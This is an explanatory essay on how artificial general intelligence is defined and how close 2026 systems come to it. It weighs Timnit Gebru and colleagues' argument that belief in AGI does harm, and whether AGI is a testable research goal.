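# Whether to Pursue Artificial General Intelligence, and the Harm Done by Believing It Has Been Reached

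## What AGI means and how close present systems come to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can. Chess programs and spelling checkers are not AGI, because each does only one job. Beyond that, researchers disagree about which tasks count, how well the machine must do them, and whom it should be compared with. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build AGI. Their best-known products are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

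The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and other critics hold that AGI should not be a goal of research. They argue in part that people who believe AGI has arrived, or soon will, act on that belief and can do harm even if no machine has the ability they imagine. Others reply that the research is worth doing with safeguards, meaning tests, limits, oversight and rules that keep the risk acceptable. Whether people who believe AGI is here or near are mistaken depends on what the term means and what current machines can do.

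### Definitions that pick out different machines

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and could replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book he and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces this history and quotes the book. The book describes systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones that they did not know about when they were built. This description doesn't compare the systems with people, so a machine could satisfy it and still do worse than a schoolchild at most things.

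Nearly all later definitions compare machines with humans. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) collected nine of them in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and its investor Microsoft went further in a contract that tied AGI to profits. Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on results, but they point out that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that a machine able to do a job may never be used for it, for legal or ethical reasons. Measuring AGI by paid work also involves a judgement about what is worth doing, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition they examine involves a judgement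 of this kind.

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. They rate a system on its performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, or the range of tasks it does that well. They judge only results, so a system need not be conscious or think as people do. They exclude physical skills but include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help. A system reaches a level when it meets that level's minimum performance on most tasks, though it may do far better on some.

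| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | A single-purpose system at this level | Whose idea of AGI fits here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | Legg |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, an image generator | |
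| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, a player of the board game Go | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | (superintelligence) |

The rows describe very different levels of ability. An Emerging system drafts a contract about as well as someone with no legal training, while an Exceptional one drafts it better than 99 lawyers in 100. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Where to place OpenAI's charter is also debatable, because it gives no percentile. A reader who takes "humans" to mean the average worker would place it two levels lower, at Competent.

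Even people who use the same label can mean different things by it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Morris and colleagues' Competent level. Morris and colleagues, however, take their percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English is compared with that of fluent writers. The median human cannot program a computer or read a medical scan, so on specialist tasks the first definition requires almost no ability, while the second requires that of a working professional. Burnell and colleagues use a third population, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

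Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets a higher bar for AGI than any of these. In September 2026 Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI. Their opening essay reserves the term for a machine with every mental ability that people have, not just most of them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) covers the "Einstein Test" that Hassabis has also proposed, in which a system is trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human being would pass, so the test measures AI against the most capable people rather than against what people typically do, as Legg's phrase does.

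Legg has split the term to make room for both. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to another of Legg's wordings, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus calls it a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two had publicly discussed a year earlier. The complaint has some force, because Legg has put his name to several different thresholds as a co-author of the papers by Morris, Burnell and Genewein and a signatory of the institute's essay. The thresholds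 may differ only because general ability has no natural cutoff, however, and not because Legg is being evasive.

Measures of AGI also differ in how they combine scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten areas and averages the scores, giving each area equal weight. Burnell and colleagues use ten faculties too, from perception and memory to social cognition, but they keep the scores separate and look for the lowest. They think a system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. If the two lists were the same, a machine with perfect scores in nine areas and no lasting memory would average 90% with a lowest score of zero, and on its second day at a job it would remember nothing it had learned on the first.

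### What systems can do at the end of 2026

The best AI systems now do things that very few people can do, and some that nobody had done. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. In mathematics, an OpenAI system proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI also produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones. In programming, AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Working on its own, AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let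 users gain privileges they should not have, and drafted fixes for them.

Three years earlier, in September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other things. They gave mathematics as their main example of a weak area.

Present systems still have weaknesses, though not where someone used to judging people would expect them. The directors of the DeepMind Institute wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expected those gaps to close soon. According to a French report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), they also concede that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. The best-measured failure at an ordinary task involves memory. A new employee remembers in March what a colleague explained in February, without anybody arranging it. Hendrycks and colleagues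 found that the models they examined did well on stored knowledge but had a critical deficit in this kind of long-term storage. On their scale, GPT-4 reached 27% and its successor GPT-5 reached 57%. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so those scores are out of date. The uneven profile, which researchers call "jagged", has persisted. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI.

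How close AI seems to AGI also depends on which system a person has in mind. Many of these feats took a great deal of expensive computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Until prices fall that far, a laboratory's best result is little guide to what the assistant on someone's phone can do. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, and acknowledge the awkward consequence that giving a model a calculator then makes it seem more intelligent. Users may also fail to get the best results a system can produce. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best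 pictures.

### Who says that AGI is here

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed that the chatbots of that summer were already AGI. They took generality to be the property that matters, and thought these models were general enough because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task in many languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues answered that AGI requires performance as well as generality, so a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet AGI.

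That answer was right on the evidence of 2023, at least for anyone who uses "AGI" to mean something comparable to a skilled adult. It is weaker now because the examples it relied on, coding and mathematics, have since become the systems' strongest areas. A defender of the 2023 claim could say that it was merely early. An opponent has to shift the objection to other abilities, such as memory or consistency, roughly as the directors of the DeepMind Institute have done.

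Agüera y Arcas has meanwhile moved to a different view. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that can together do more than any one model. If this is right, a test of a single model could miss AGI for years while a few thousand copies working together already met the definition.

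Constantin reports that Legg, who coined the term AGI for computer scientists, told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Legg had earlier given even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. Hassabis, who uses a stricter definition, expects AGI within two to three years. Both run or helped to found a company that is building AGI, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. But neither says AGI has been achieved, even though that claim would flatter the company most.

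Legg has also proposed a test for minimal AGI. A system would first have to pass a full set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of its workings would then search for weak points for months, and if they found none, the system would count as minimal AGI. Few of the people who say that AGI is here have evidence close to this. The test is also much more demanding than most definitions require, since a handful of failures would not disqualify a system under any definition that says "most tasks".

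### Four cases of belief and ability

Belief in AGI means believing, rightly or wrongly, that general intelligence has been reached or is close. Since either the belief or the ability can be present without the other, there are four cases to consider, and they raise different worries.

If a machine lacks the ability and nobody thinks otherwise, there is nothing to dispute. If it has the ability and people know it, they may still suffer from what the machine does or what others do with it, but it is very hard to separate the harm caused by the belief from the harm caused by the machine.

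The ability may also be present while most people deny it. Critics of hype tend to overlook this case, but recent history gives some reason to take it seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and the forecasters with the best record on world events underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised in six months came in six to eighteen. The comparison shows that informed people can underestimate the pace of progress for a year and a half. It does not show that anyone has failed to notice AGI once it is here, which is a different error.

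In the remaining case, people believe machines have the ability when they do not. The dispute began with this case, which has a long history. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This is also the clearest case for the critics' argument, because any harm that results must come from the belief and the people who spread it, rather than from the ability.

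In 2023, AI systems were at the Emerging level on most tasks, and a critic could say with some confidence that anyone who treated them as equal to a skilled professional was wrong about nearly every task. Today, whether a system lacks the ability that a person credits it with depends on the task. Someone who trusts a leading system to check a proof may be entirely right, but may be wrong to trust it to keep track of a client's affairs over several months.

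Uneven abilities also make AI systems easy to misjudge. In people, skill at something hard is decent evidence of skill at something easy, so we can trust a colleague who can prove a theorem to remember a meeting. That inference fails for a system with uneven abilities, and someone who correctly identifies what it does best can wrongly assume it does everything else well. Testing it once on a task does little to correct the mistake because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task.

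A belief about what AI models can do may be false of one year's models and true of the next year's, even if the person who holds it has learned nothing new. Anyone studying the harm done by such beliefs therefore has to record the date and the model along with the belief.

For these reasons it is more useful to compare people's beliefs about a system with its abilities one task at a time. Over-reliance means trusting a system with a task more than its performance on that task warrants. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in a system matches how often it is right. Researchers can measure both without first defining AGI. These measurements are only indirect evidence about the original complaint, which concerned a belief in general ability, because a person can rely too much on a chatbot for tax advice without having any opinion about AGI.

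### Three questions that people run together

Even if AGI were impossible, whether belief in it does harm would depend on what people do when they think a machine has general intelligence, and on the results.

Morris and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as a "north-star goal" for many in AI. Whether the field should pursue AGI is a separate question from whether believing it has been reached does harm. Quacks have done great damage by persuading patients that a cure for cancer exists, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop looking for one. A goal could also be too vague to test against, or based on too narrow a view of what is valuable, even if the public had never heard of it.

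Whether the research should continue is a practical question that depends on facts irrelevant to the other two questions, such as who would carry on if one laboratory stopped and how good the safeguards are. Someone may think AGI is a bad goal and still want the work to continue for the proofs and software repairs, or think it is an excellent goal and want the work to go more slowly. Legg, Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist, seems to be close to the latter view. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its releases of the most advanced models without pausing them, Legg called the idea "worth considering".

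## The argument that belief in AGI does harm by itself

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA, a large language model made for conversation, was sentient. "I know a person when I talk to it," Lemoine said. Google dismissed the claim, and when Lemoine took it to outside experts, the company put him on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy.

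Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (2022) wrote in *We Warned Google*, an opinion article for the same newspaper a week later, that they had foreseen this. They had led Google's Ethical AI team together, and in 2020 they had worked with the linguist Emily M. Bender and others on a paper about the dangers of large language models. They say Google fired them over it, though according to Time the company maintains that Gebru resigned. The paper came out the next year as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The term "stochastic parrot" means a language model that strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to what the words mean.

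Lemoine thought LaMDA could feel, which is different from thinking it could do any intellectual task, since a machine might do every job in an office and feel nothing. Gebru and Mitchell treat the two beliefs together because they think that fluent text produces both and that the same companies profit from both. Treating them together works better for some harms than for others, because the beliefs can lead people to act differently. People may hesitate to switch off a chatbot if they think it has feelings, or let it manage a company's accounts if they think it has general intelligence.

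### The premises

Gebru and Mitchell were writing for a newspaper and did not set out their argument in steps. With some help from the earlier paper, it comes to roughly this:

1. People readily see understanding and intention in fluent language, whether or not anything lies behind it.
2. Companies that are trying to build AGI gain from this tendency, and their leaders encourage it, with help from the press.
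3. People who believe that a system understands, feels or has general intelligence treat it and its makers differently from people who think it is a program with faults.
4. Some of this different treatment harms people, and it does so even if the belief is false.
5. Developers could avoid much of the harm by building models for particular tasks, which others can then judge on those tasks.
6. Scientists and engineers should therefore do that, and stop claiming to be creating a superior intelligence.

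The first premise has the best support. Bender, Gebru and colleagues point out that people understand each other partly by guessing at what the other person believes and intends. We do this even with a letter from a stranger, by forming a rough picture of the writer. Readers form the same kind of picture when a language model produces the text, although it matches no one. This claim is about readers, so it does not depend on how good the model is. Lemoine is only one case, but he worked on responsible AI at the company that made LaMDA, so he was better placed than most users to know what it was.

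To support the second premise, Gebru and Mitchell quote people in the industry. Some AI leaders had suggested that current systems might be "slightly conscious". Agüera y Arcas, who would claim a year later that chatbots were already AGI, had dismissed Lemoine's belief in LaMDA's sentience, but had also described LaMDA in the *Economist* as an "artificial cerebral cortex". These quotations show that influential people talked this way, but not that the talk produced beliefs like Lemoine's, since Lemoine had spent time with the chatbot and could have formed his belief from that alone.

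The argument depends most on premises 3 and 4, which are causal claims about what people do once they hold the belief. The article has the least evidence for these two premises.

The conclusion is also milder than the one usually associated with Gebru. The article contrasts building useful models with *claiming* to create a superior intelligence, and it does not say that nobody may try to create one. The 2021 paper asks researchers to "carefully weigh these risks while pursuing this research direction". But it draws what it calls a bright line at software that imitates human behaviour, and says developers should understand the effects on society before going ahead. To conclude that nobody should aim at AGI, a critic needs further premises, such as that nobody could safety-test a system with no defined purpose.

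### Five routes from belief to harm

Belief in AGI does harm most directly by leading people to rely on systems too much. People who mistake a system's fluency for understanding check its output less. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. A reader who didn't know Arabic could not tell from the fluent Hebrew that the translation was wrong.

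This case shows how much damage misplaced trust can do, but it is awkward evidence for an argument about AGI. People can trust a translation without believing in general intelligence, and the software did a single task, as Gebru and Mitchell recommend. Belief in AGI would make matters worse by leading people to trust a system on tasks nobody has tested it on.

A second alleged harm is misplaced blame. Gebru and Mitchell write that if a product is sentient, any wrongdoing seems to be "the work of an independent being" and no longer that of the company and the people in it who made the decisions. Gebru made the same complaint about the word "intelligent" in an interview with The Markup, saying that such language lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. In a 2026 *WIRED* interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026), she responded to talk of AI models that "went rogue" by asking,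 "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls down, she said, people ask who built it so badly, not whether the bridge was ethical.

The comparison works well for responsibility but poorly for engineering. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear, whereas the developers of a language model do not write its behaviour line by line and often have to run experiments to find out what training has produced. Asking why a model did something is therefore a sensible part of the inquiry, but the answer shouldn't excuse anyone. In many places the law holds a dog's owner responsible when the dog bites someone, even if the dog acted by itself. Blame moves from maker to machine only if judges, journalists or the public wrongly infer from "the system acted by itself" that nobody is answerable for it.

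Belief in AGI may also draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Gebru and Mitchell's main example comes from a study of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Researchers gave it the words "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66 of 100 continuations involved violence. Concern about a future superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks) can crowd out such problems, because a small chance of losing everything seems to outweigh any certain but limited damage. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026), Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not about climate change. She said he replied that climate change would not kill every human, and that AI could.

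Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a version of the same problem in research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, a Google language model, and researchers put a great deal of work into measuring how well such models did on tests of understanding. They thought this work might not bring anyone closer to machines that understand language, and that it took time away from methods that need less data and could serve more languages. The 26% figure shows that BERT was popular but is little evidence of waste, since a researcher can cite a model to criticise it or to build something smaller.

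This argument depends on people having a fixed amount of attention, so that any they give to the risk of extinction leaves less for the problem of discrimination. That may be wrong, because alarm about one danger from AI could make people more interested in the others. Researchers have since tested this experimentally.

The fourth route concerns money and data. Gebru and Mitchell describe AGI as an imagined system that can do any task a human can do "tirelessly and without pay", which has obvious appeal to investors. They write that companies pursuing it were already gathering and labelling huge amounts of data, often without informed consent and through exploitative labour practices. A grand enough goal makes these practices easier to excuse, because people who expect the machine to cure diseases and end poverty can dismiss asking each photographer or novelist for permission as a formality.

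Companies that don't believe in AGI also take data without asking, as many advertising firms have done. The goal of building AGI has more effect on how much data a company takes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much data as they can document. A developer building a tool to transcribe medical notes could follow this advice, but one who wants a system that can do everything has a reason to take all the data available.

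Regulation is the fifth route, and Gebru has recently given it more weight. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that AI executives present their products as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days earlier, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Goodman (2026) opens the same interview with the signing in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

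Lawmakers who see a chatbot as an unprecedented intelligence, rather than an ordinary product covered by the laws on faulty products, will think they need new rules. They will turn for advice to the few people who claim to understand it, most of whom work for the companies. But the same belief can also have the opposite effect, because a legislator who thinks AGI is close and might kill people has a strong reason to want licences and outside inspections. Which effect is stronger depends on politics, so a critic can't predict it from the belief alone.

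These routes differ in who has to hold the belief, and in whether the harm disappears if the belief turns out to be true.

| Route | Whose belief matters | Does the harm require the belief to be false? | A remedy that leaves the research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | users | yes | publish error rates for each task |
| Blame moved to the machine | courts, journalists, the public | no | hold makers liable |
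| Attention drawn from present harms | the press, funders, researchers | no | pay for work on present harms |
| Money and data taken for the goal | investors, company staff | no | require consent and fair pay |
| Lighter regulation | lawmakers | no | apply existing law |

Over-reliance is misplaced trust by definition, so it requires a false belief. The other four harms could occur even if AGI arrived tomorrow. A novelist whose books a company took without permission would have the same grievance whether or not the company built AGI. So the common reply to Gebru, that AI has become far more capable than she admits, answers only the complaint about over-reliance, even if it is true.

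### What a wrong belief costs

Over-reliance is easier to measure in an invented example. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to decide 1,000 claims. Each uncaught error costs the company $500. It can pay a person $20 to review a decision, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. The company must review either every decision or none.

| True error rate | Cost without review | Cost with review |
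|---|---|---|
| 1% (10 errors) | 10 × $500 = $5,000 | $20,000 + 1 × $500 = $20,500 |
| 8% (80 errors) | 80 × $500 = $40,000 | $20,000 + 8 × $500 = $24,000 |

If the managers believe that the system errs 1% of the time, they will skip the review, since at that rate it would cost $15,500 more than it saves. If the true rate is 8%, they lose $40,000 instead of the $24,000 they would have lost with the review. Their mistaken belief costs them $16,000, whether they got it from an advertisement, a news story about AGI, or watching the system prove a theorem.

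The managers could also make the opposite mistake. They read about unreliable chatbots and assume an error rate of 8%, but the system they bought errs only 1% of the time. They review everything and spend $20,500, when skipping the review would have lost them $5,000. Their disbelief costs them $15,500, almost as much as belief did. People who worry about hype rarely count this kind of loss. It can also harm patients, for example when a hospital ignores a tool that would have caught a tumour.

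A wrong belief also does no damage unless it changes a decision. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 90% of errors, which cost $500 each. It saves an average of $450 for every error the system makes, so it pays for itself when the error rate is above 20/450, or about 4.4%. Managers who believe the rate is 1% when it is really 4% still make the right choice by skipping the review. Their mistake would do harm only if the believed and true rates were on opposite sides of 4.4%. To show that belief in AGI does harm through over-reliance, one must therefore show that people overrate AI enough to change what they do on a task where it matters.

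So far the insurer has paid for its own errors. If a wrongly rejected claim instead costs the claimant $500 and the insurer nothing, the insurer saves $20,000 by skipping the review, even if it knows that the error rate is 8%. The claimants lose an extra $36,000. No false belief is involved, so correcting people's ideas about AI would not change the insurer's decision, but making it liable for its errors would. This supports Gebru and Mitchell's point about accountability, but it also suggests that some of the harm they attribute to belief happens because companies don't have to pay for their mistakes.

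### Does the harm count against the research?

Even if all five routes are real, a critic still has to show that the harm counts against AGI research, not just against the way companies design and sell the results.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues supply part of the case for separating the two. They discuss automatic captions, which can help deaf people and had improved partly because of language models. They write that if good captions turn out to need large models, researchers should treat these models as a technology with both good and bad uses, keep the captions, and look for ways to limit the harm from synthetic text. They suggest watermarking such text so it can be detected, and regulating its use. The same reasoning could apply to uses in mathematics or medicine.

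In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes this position much further. He describes a system with fluent language, a warm personality, a long memory, apparent motives and the freedom to act on its own, which would convince many people that it was conscious, although he thinks it would not be. He thinks developers could build one within two or three years of writing, mostly with existing technology. He sees no evidence that current systems are conscious and calls the question a distraction for now, because the illusion is enough to change what people do. He expects some users to become dependent or deluded and others to campaign for the rights of AI systems, which he thinks would take attention from the welfare of people and animals and deepen existing social divisions.

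This is nearly Gebru and Mitchell's argument with "conscious" in place of "generally intelligent". Both arguments start from people's readiness to see minds in text, and in both the harm does not depend on whether the belief is true. But Suleyman draws a different conclusion. He wants companies to stop encouraging the idea that their products are conscious, and to design products that present themselves only as AI. He suggests that products include moments, perhaps required by law, that remind users of the system's limits. He still considers it desirable to build assistants with memory and autonomy if developers do it properly. He has apparently kept to this view. *The Industry That Cannot Describe What It Has Built* (2026), an unsigned blog post, discusses an article in *Nature* in which he argued that AI systems "hijack" human empathy.

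If two people can accept almost the same premises and still disagree about whether to continue, the premises don't settle that question. Suleyman does have a commercial interest in his answer, because changing how an assistant talks costs Microsoft much less than not building one.

His own essay also gives a reason to doubt that design can be separated so neatly from research. He writes that seemingly conscious AI will appear only if somebody engineers it, but he also calls its arrival inevitable, since anyone with a laptop could assemble the parts. If so, restraint by the large companies won't prevent it. Developers could also produce it unintentionally. In an article from IBM, a researcher named Rossi said that they can add natural language, memory and empathy because each is useful, and that together these features create the illusion of consciousness. The problem is worse for AGI than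 for consciousness, because researchers who try to build a machine that can do what people can do will, if they make progress, produce the behaviour that leads people to believe they have succeeded.

Money is another obstacle to separation. Training the largest models costs so much that investors will pay only if they expect an enormous return, and the promise of AGI is one of the few things that could justify that expectation. A laboratory that described its work modestly might never get the money to do it. I don't think this objection can be dismissed for commercial laboratories, although it applies more to how research is funded than to the research itself. Gebru seems to agree that funding is the problem. When Satyanarayana (2026) asked her what needs to change in American science, in *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for *Scientific American*, she first named funding, which she wants to separate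 from corporations and the military.

Belief in a machine's abilities can come true as the machine improves, unlike the belief that a chatbot is conscious, which, if Suleyman is right, will stay false however good chatbots become. In the insurance example, cutting the error rate from 8% to 1% through research would reduce the loss to managers who skip the review from $40,000 to $5,000, even if their beliefs stayed the same. Research can therefore remove some over-reliance as well as cause it, at least if people's expectations don't rise as fast as the systems improve.

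A critic who treats the harm as a reason to stop, then, also has to argue that nobody can pursue AGI without spreading the belief. This is nearly true for the harms involving money and data, as long as private investors pay for the work. It is much less true for over-reliance and blame, because a regulator can demand error rates for each task, and a court can hold a company liable whatever the company calls its product. Even if research can't avoid a harm, someone still has to weigh that harm against the value of the research.

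### Gebru's position in 2026

Gebru has not softened her view as AI has improved. She told Satyanarayana in June 2026 that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers were neglecting basic practices such as proper documentation and keeping test questions out of the training data. In August, on Democracy Now!, she repeated the objection that internet text mostly carries the views of dominant groups. In October she accused Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing. She told Duran in November that she keeps having to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist".

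Her memoir, *Deep Unlearning* (2027), is due out in the United States in February and in Britain in March. Verso, its British publisher, calls it "part autobiography, part manifesto". Until it comes out, the interviews are the best guide to her current position.

In 2022, Gebru and Mitchell mainly complained about people who praised AI too highly. The largest change since then is that Gebru now objects just as much to people who warn that AI could kill everyone, because she thinks the warnings spread the same belief. She told Duran that she hears a coded message in them: the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

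This version of the argument reached a wider audience in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down, saying that AI might become too powerful too soon. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also complained that constant talk about the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse, while accepting that AI poses many real risks.

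The part of Gebru's case that rests on motive is weak. She told Duran that executives had been raising the alarm in pursuit of stock-market listings and defence contracts, and then that they were using the alarm as an excuse not to list. If the same talk can serve a company that wants to sell shares and a company that doesn't, we can infer very little from its usefulness about why anyone engages in it. We can infer even less about whether the warnings are true, since people with something to gain are sometimes right. Lennard makes a better argument by setting aside what the executives believe and considering the effects of their talk. But that argument needs evidence that the talk has reduced action on present harms, and the growing opposition Lennard describes suggests that, so far, people have worried about data centres anyway.

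### The premises that date from 2022

Some of what Gebru and Mitchell wrote describes language models that companies replaced long ago. The figure of 66 violent continuations in 100 comes from raw GPT-3, before developers routinely gave models the further training that turns them into assistants. The figure is good evidence that text from the internet carries prejudice into a model, but not of how often a current assistant would produce such continuations.

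Later results have complicated the claim that models do not understand language. Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave two reasons for it. One was that models like BERT had relied on accidental clues in tests of understanding, as researchers found when they removed the clues. This doesn't explain the strongest results of 2026. When an AI system proves something that no mathematician had proved, and a computer checks every step, the system has no answer in its training text to repeat and no badly written test to exploit.

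The other reason was the theoretical argument that language pairs words with meanings, but training text contains only the words, so a model trained on text has no access to meaning. A model's proof of a theorem cannot refute this, because the argument is about what the model learned from, not what it can do. Someone can hold that a system proves theorems without understanding them. But then the claim does not help predict which tasks the system will fail at, and an insurer deciding whether to pay for reviews needs to know that.

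Gebru and Mitchell also wrote that nobody had shown AGI to be feasible. This is still strictly true, since Genewein and colleagues do not count current models as AGI. In 2022 it was reasonable to infer that people who expected AGI soon were probably fooling themselves, but that inference is much harder to defend now. Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" is also harder to defend now, since it describes the best systems' memory much more accurately than their mathematical ability.

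The rest of the argument still holds. People are as ready as ever to see a mind in fluent text, and they have more reason to as models improve. The mistake also takes longer to discover. A user could have learned in an afternoon that LaMDA lacked general intelligence, but someone who believes a leading model has it today may need months of use to find the tasks it fails at.

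## The argument that AGI is the wrong goal for research

A user may need months to find the tasks a system fails at, and its developers have the same problem because they do not know what the user will ask of it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes about ideas of human extinction, use this problem to argue against the goal of AGI. They ask researchers to work on defined tasks "for which we can develop safety protocols" and to stop trying to build a system that knows everything. Their objection does not depend on anyone having mistaken a chatbot for a mind.

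### Testing a system with no stated purpose

Engineers show that a product is safe for a particular use. Wise and Wise (1994), writing about aviation, define certification as declaring a product "appropriate for a particular task" because it meets requirements set beforehand. A lift has a maximum load, and a drug has a dose and an illness it treats. Gebru and Torres call such systems well-scoped. AGI has no particular task, so in their view nobody can determine which tests it should pass. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of their paper, quotes their verdict that the quest for AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe".

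Suppose a company builds a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults. It picks 3,000 X-rays at random from the hospitals that will use the program, has doctors confirm each diagnosis, and finds that the program gets every one right. The company can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in a thousand, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. A hospital can compare that figure with its own radiologists' record, and the company can warn on the label against using the program on children.

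Now suppose the company puts 3,000 questions to a general assistant and again finds no mistakes. The arithmetic is the same, but the result holds only for questions like those in the test, and nobody can draw a random sample from everything people will ever ask. Even if the company knew the error rate on each task, it couldn't state an overall rate, because that depends on how often people request each task. Suppose the assistant errs on 0.1% of requests to draft a letter and 5% of questions about drug doses. If a tenth of requests concern doses and the rest are for letters, it errs 0.59% of the time. Once clinics adopt it and half the requests concern doses, the same assistant errs 2.55% of the time, over four times as often.

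Developers of general systems test for a list of specific dangers, such as helping an amateur make a poison or breaking into a bank's computers, rather than trying to sample everything. They also pay people to try to provoke bad behaviour, and they monitor the system after release. Several companies have published policies on which results should hold back a release. A general system can also go through the same narrow test as a specialised one. A hospital that wants to use the assistant on chest X-rays can test it on the same 3,000 cases.

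We license people in much the same way. A new doctor can do many things besides medicine, but the state licenses her only to practise medicine, and no examiner certifies that she is safe in general. By that model, a general machine acquires a stated purpose whenever somebody puts it to serious work, and the regulator certifies that use rather than the machine. The comparison is weaker for a machine with uneven abilities, because its examiners would also have to check things that they take for granted in a doctor.

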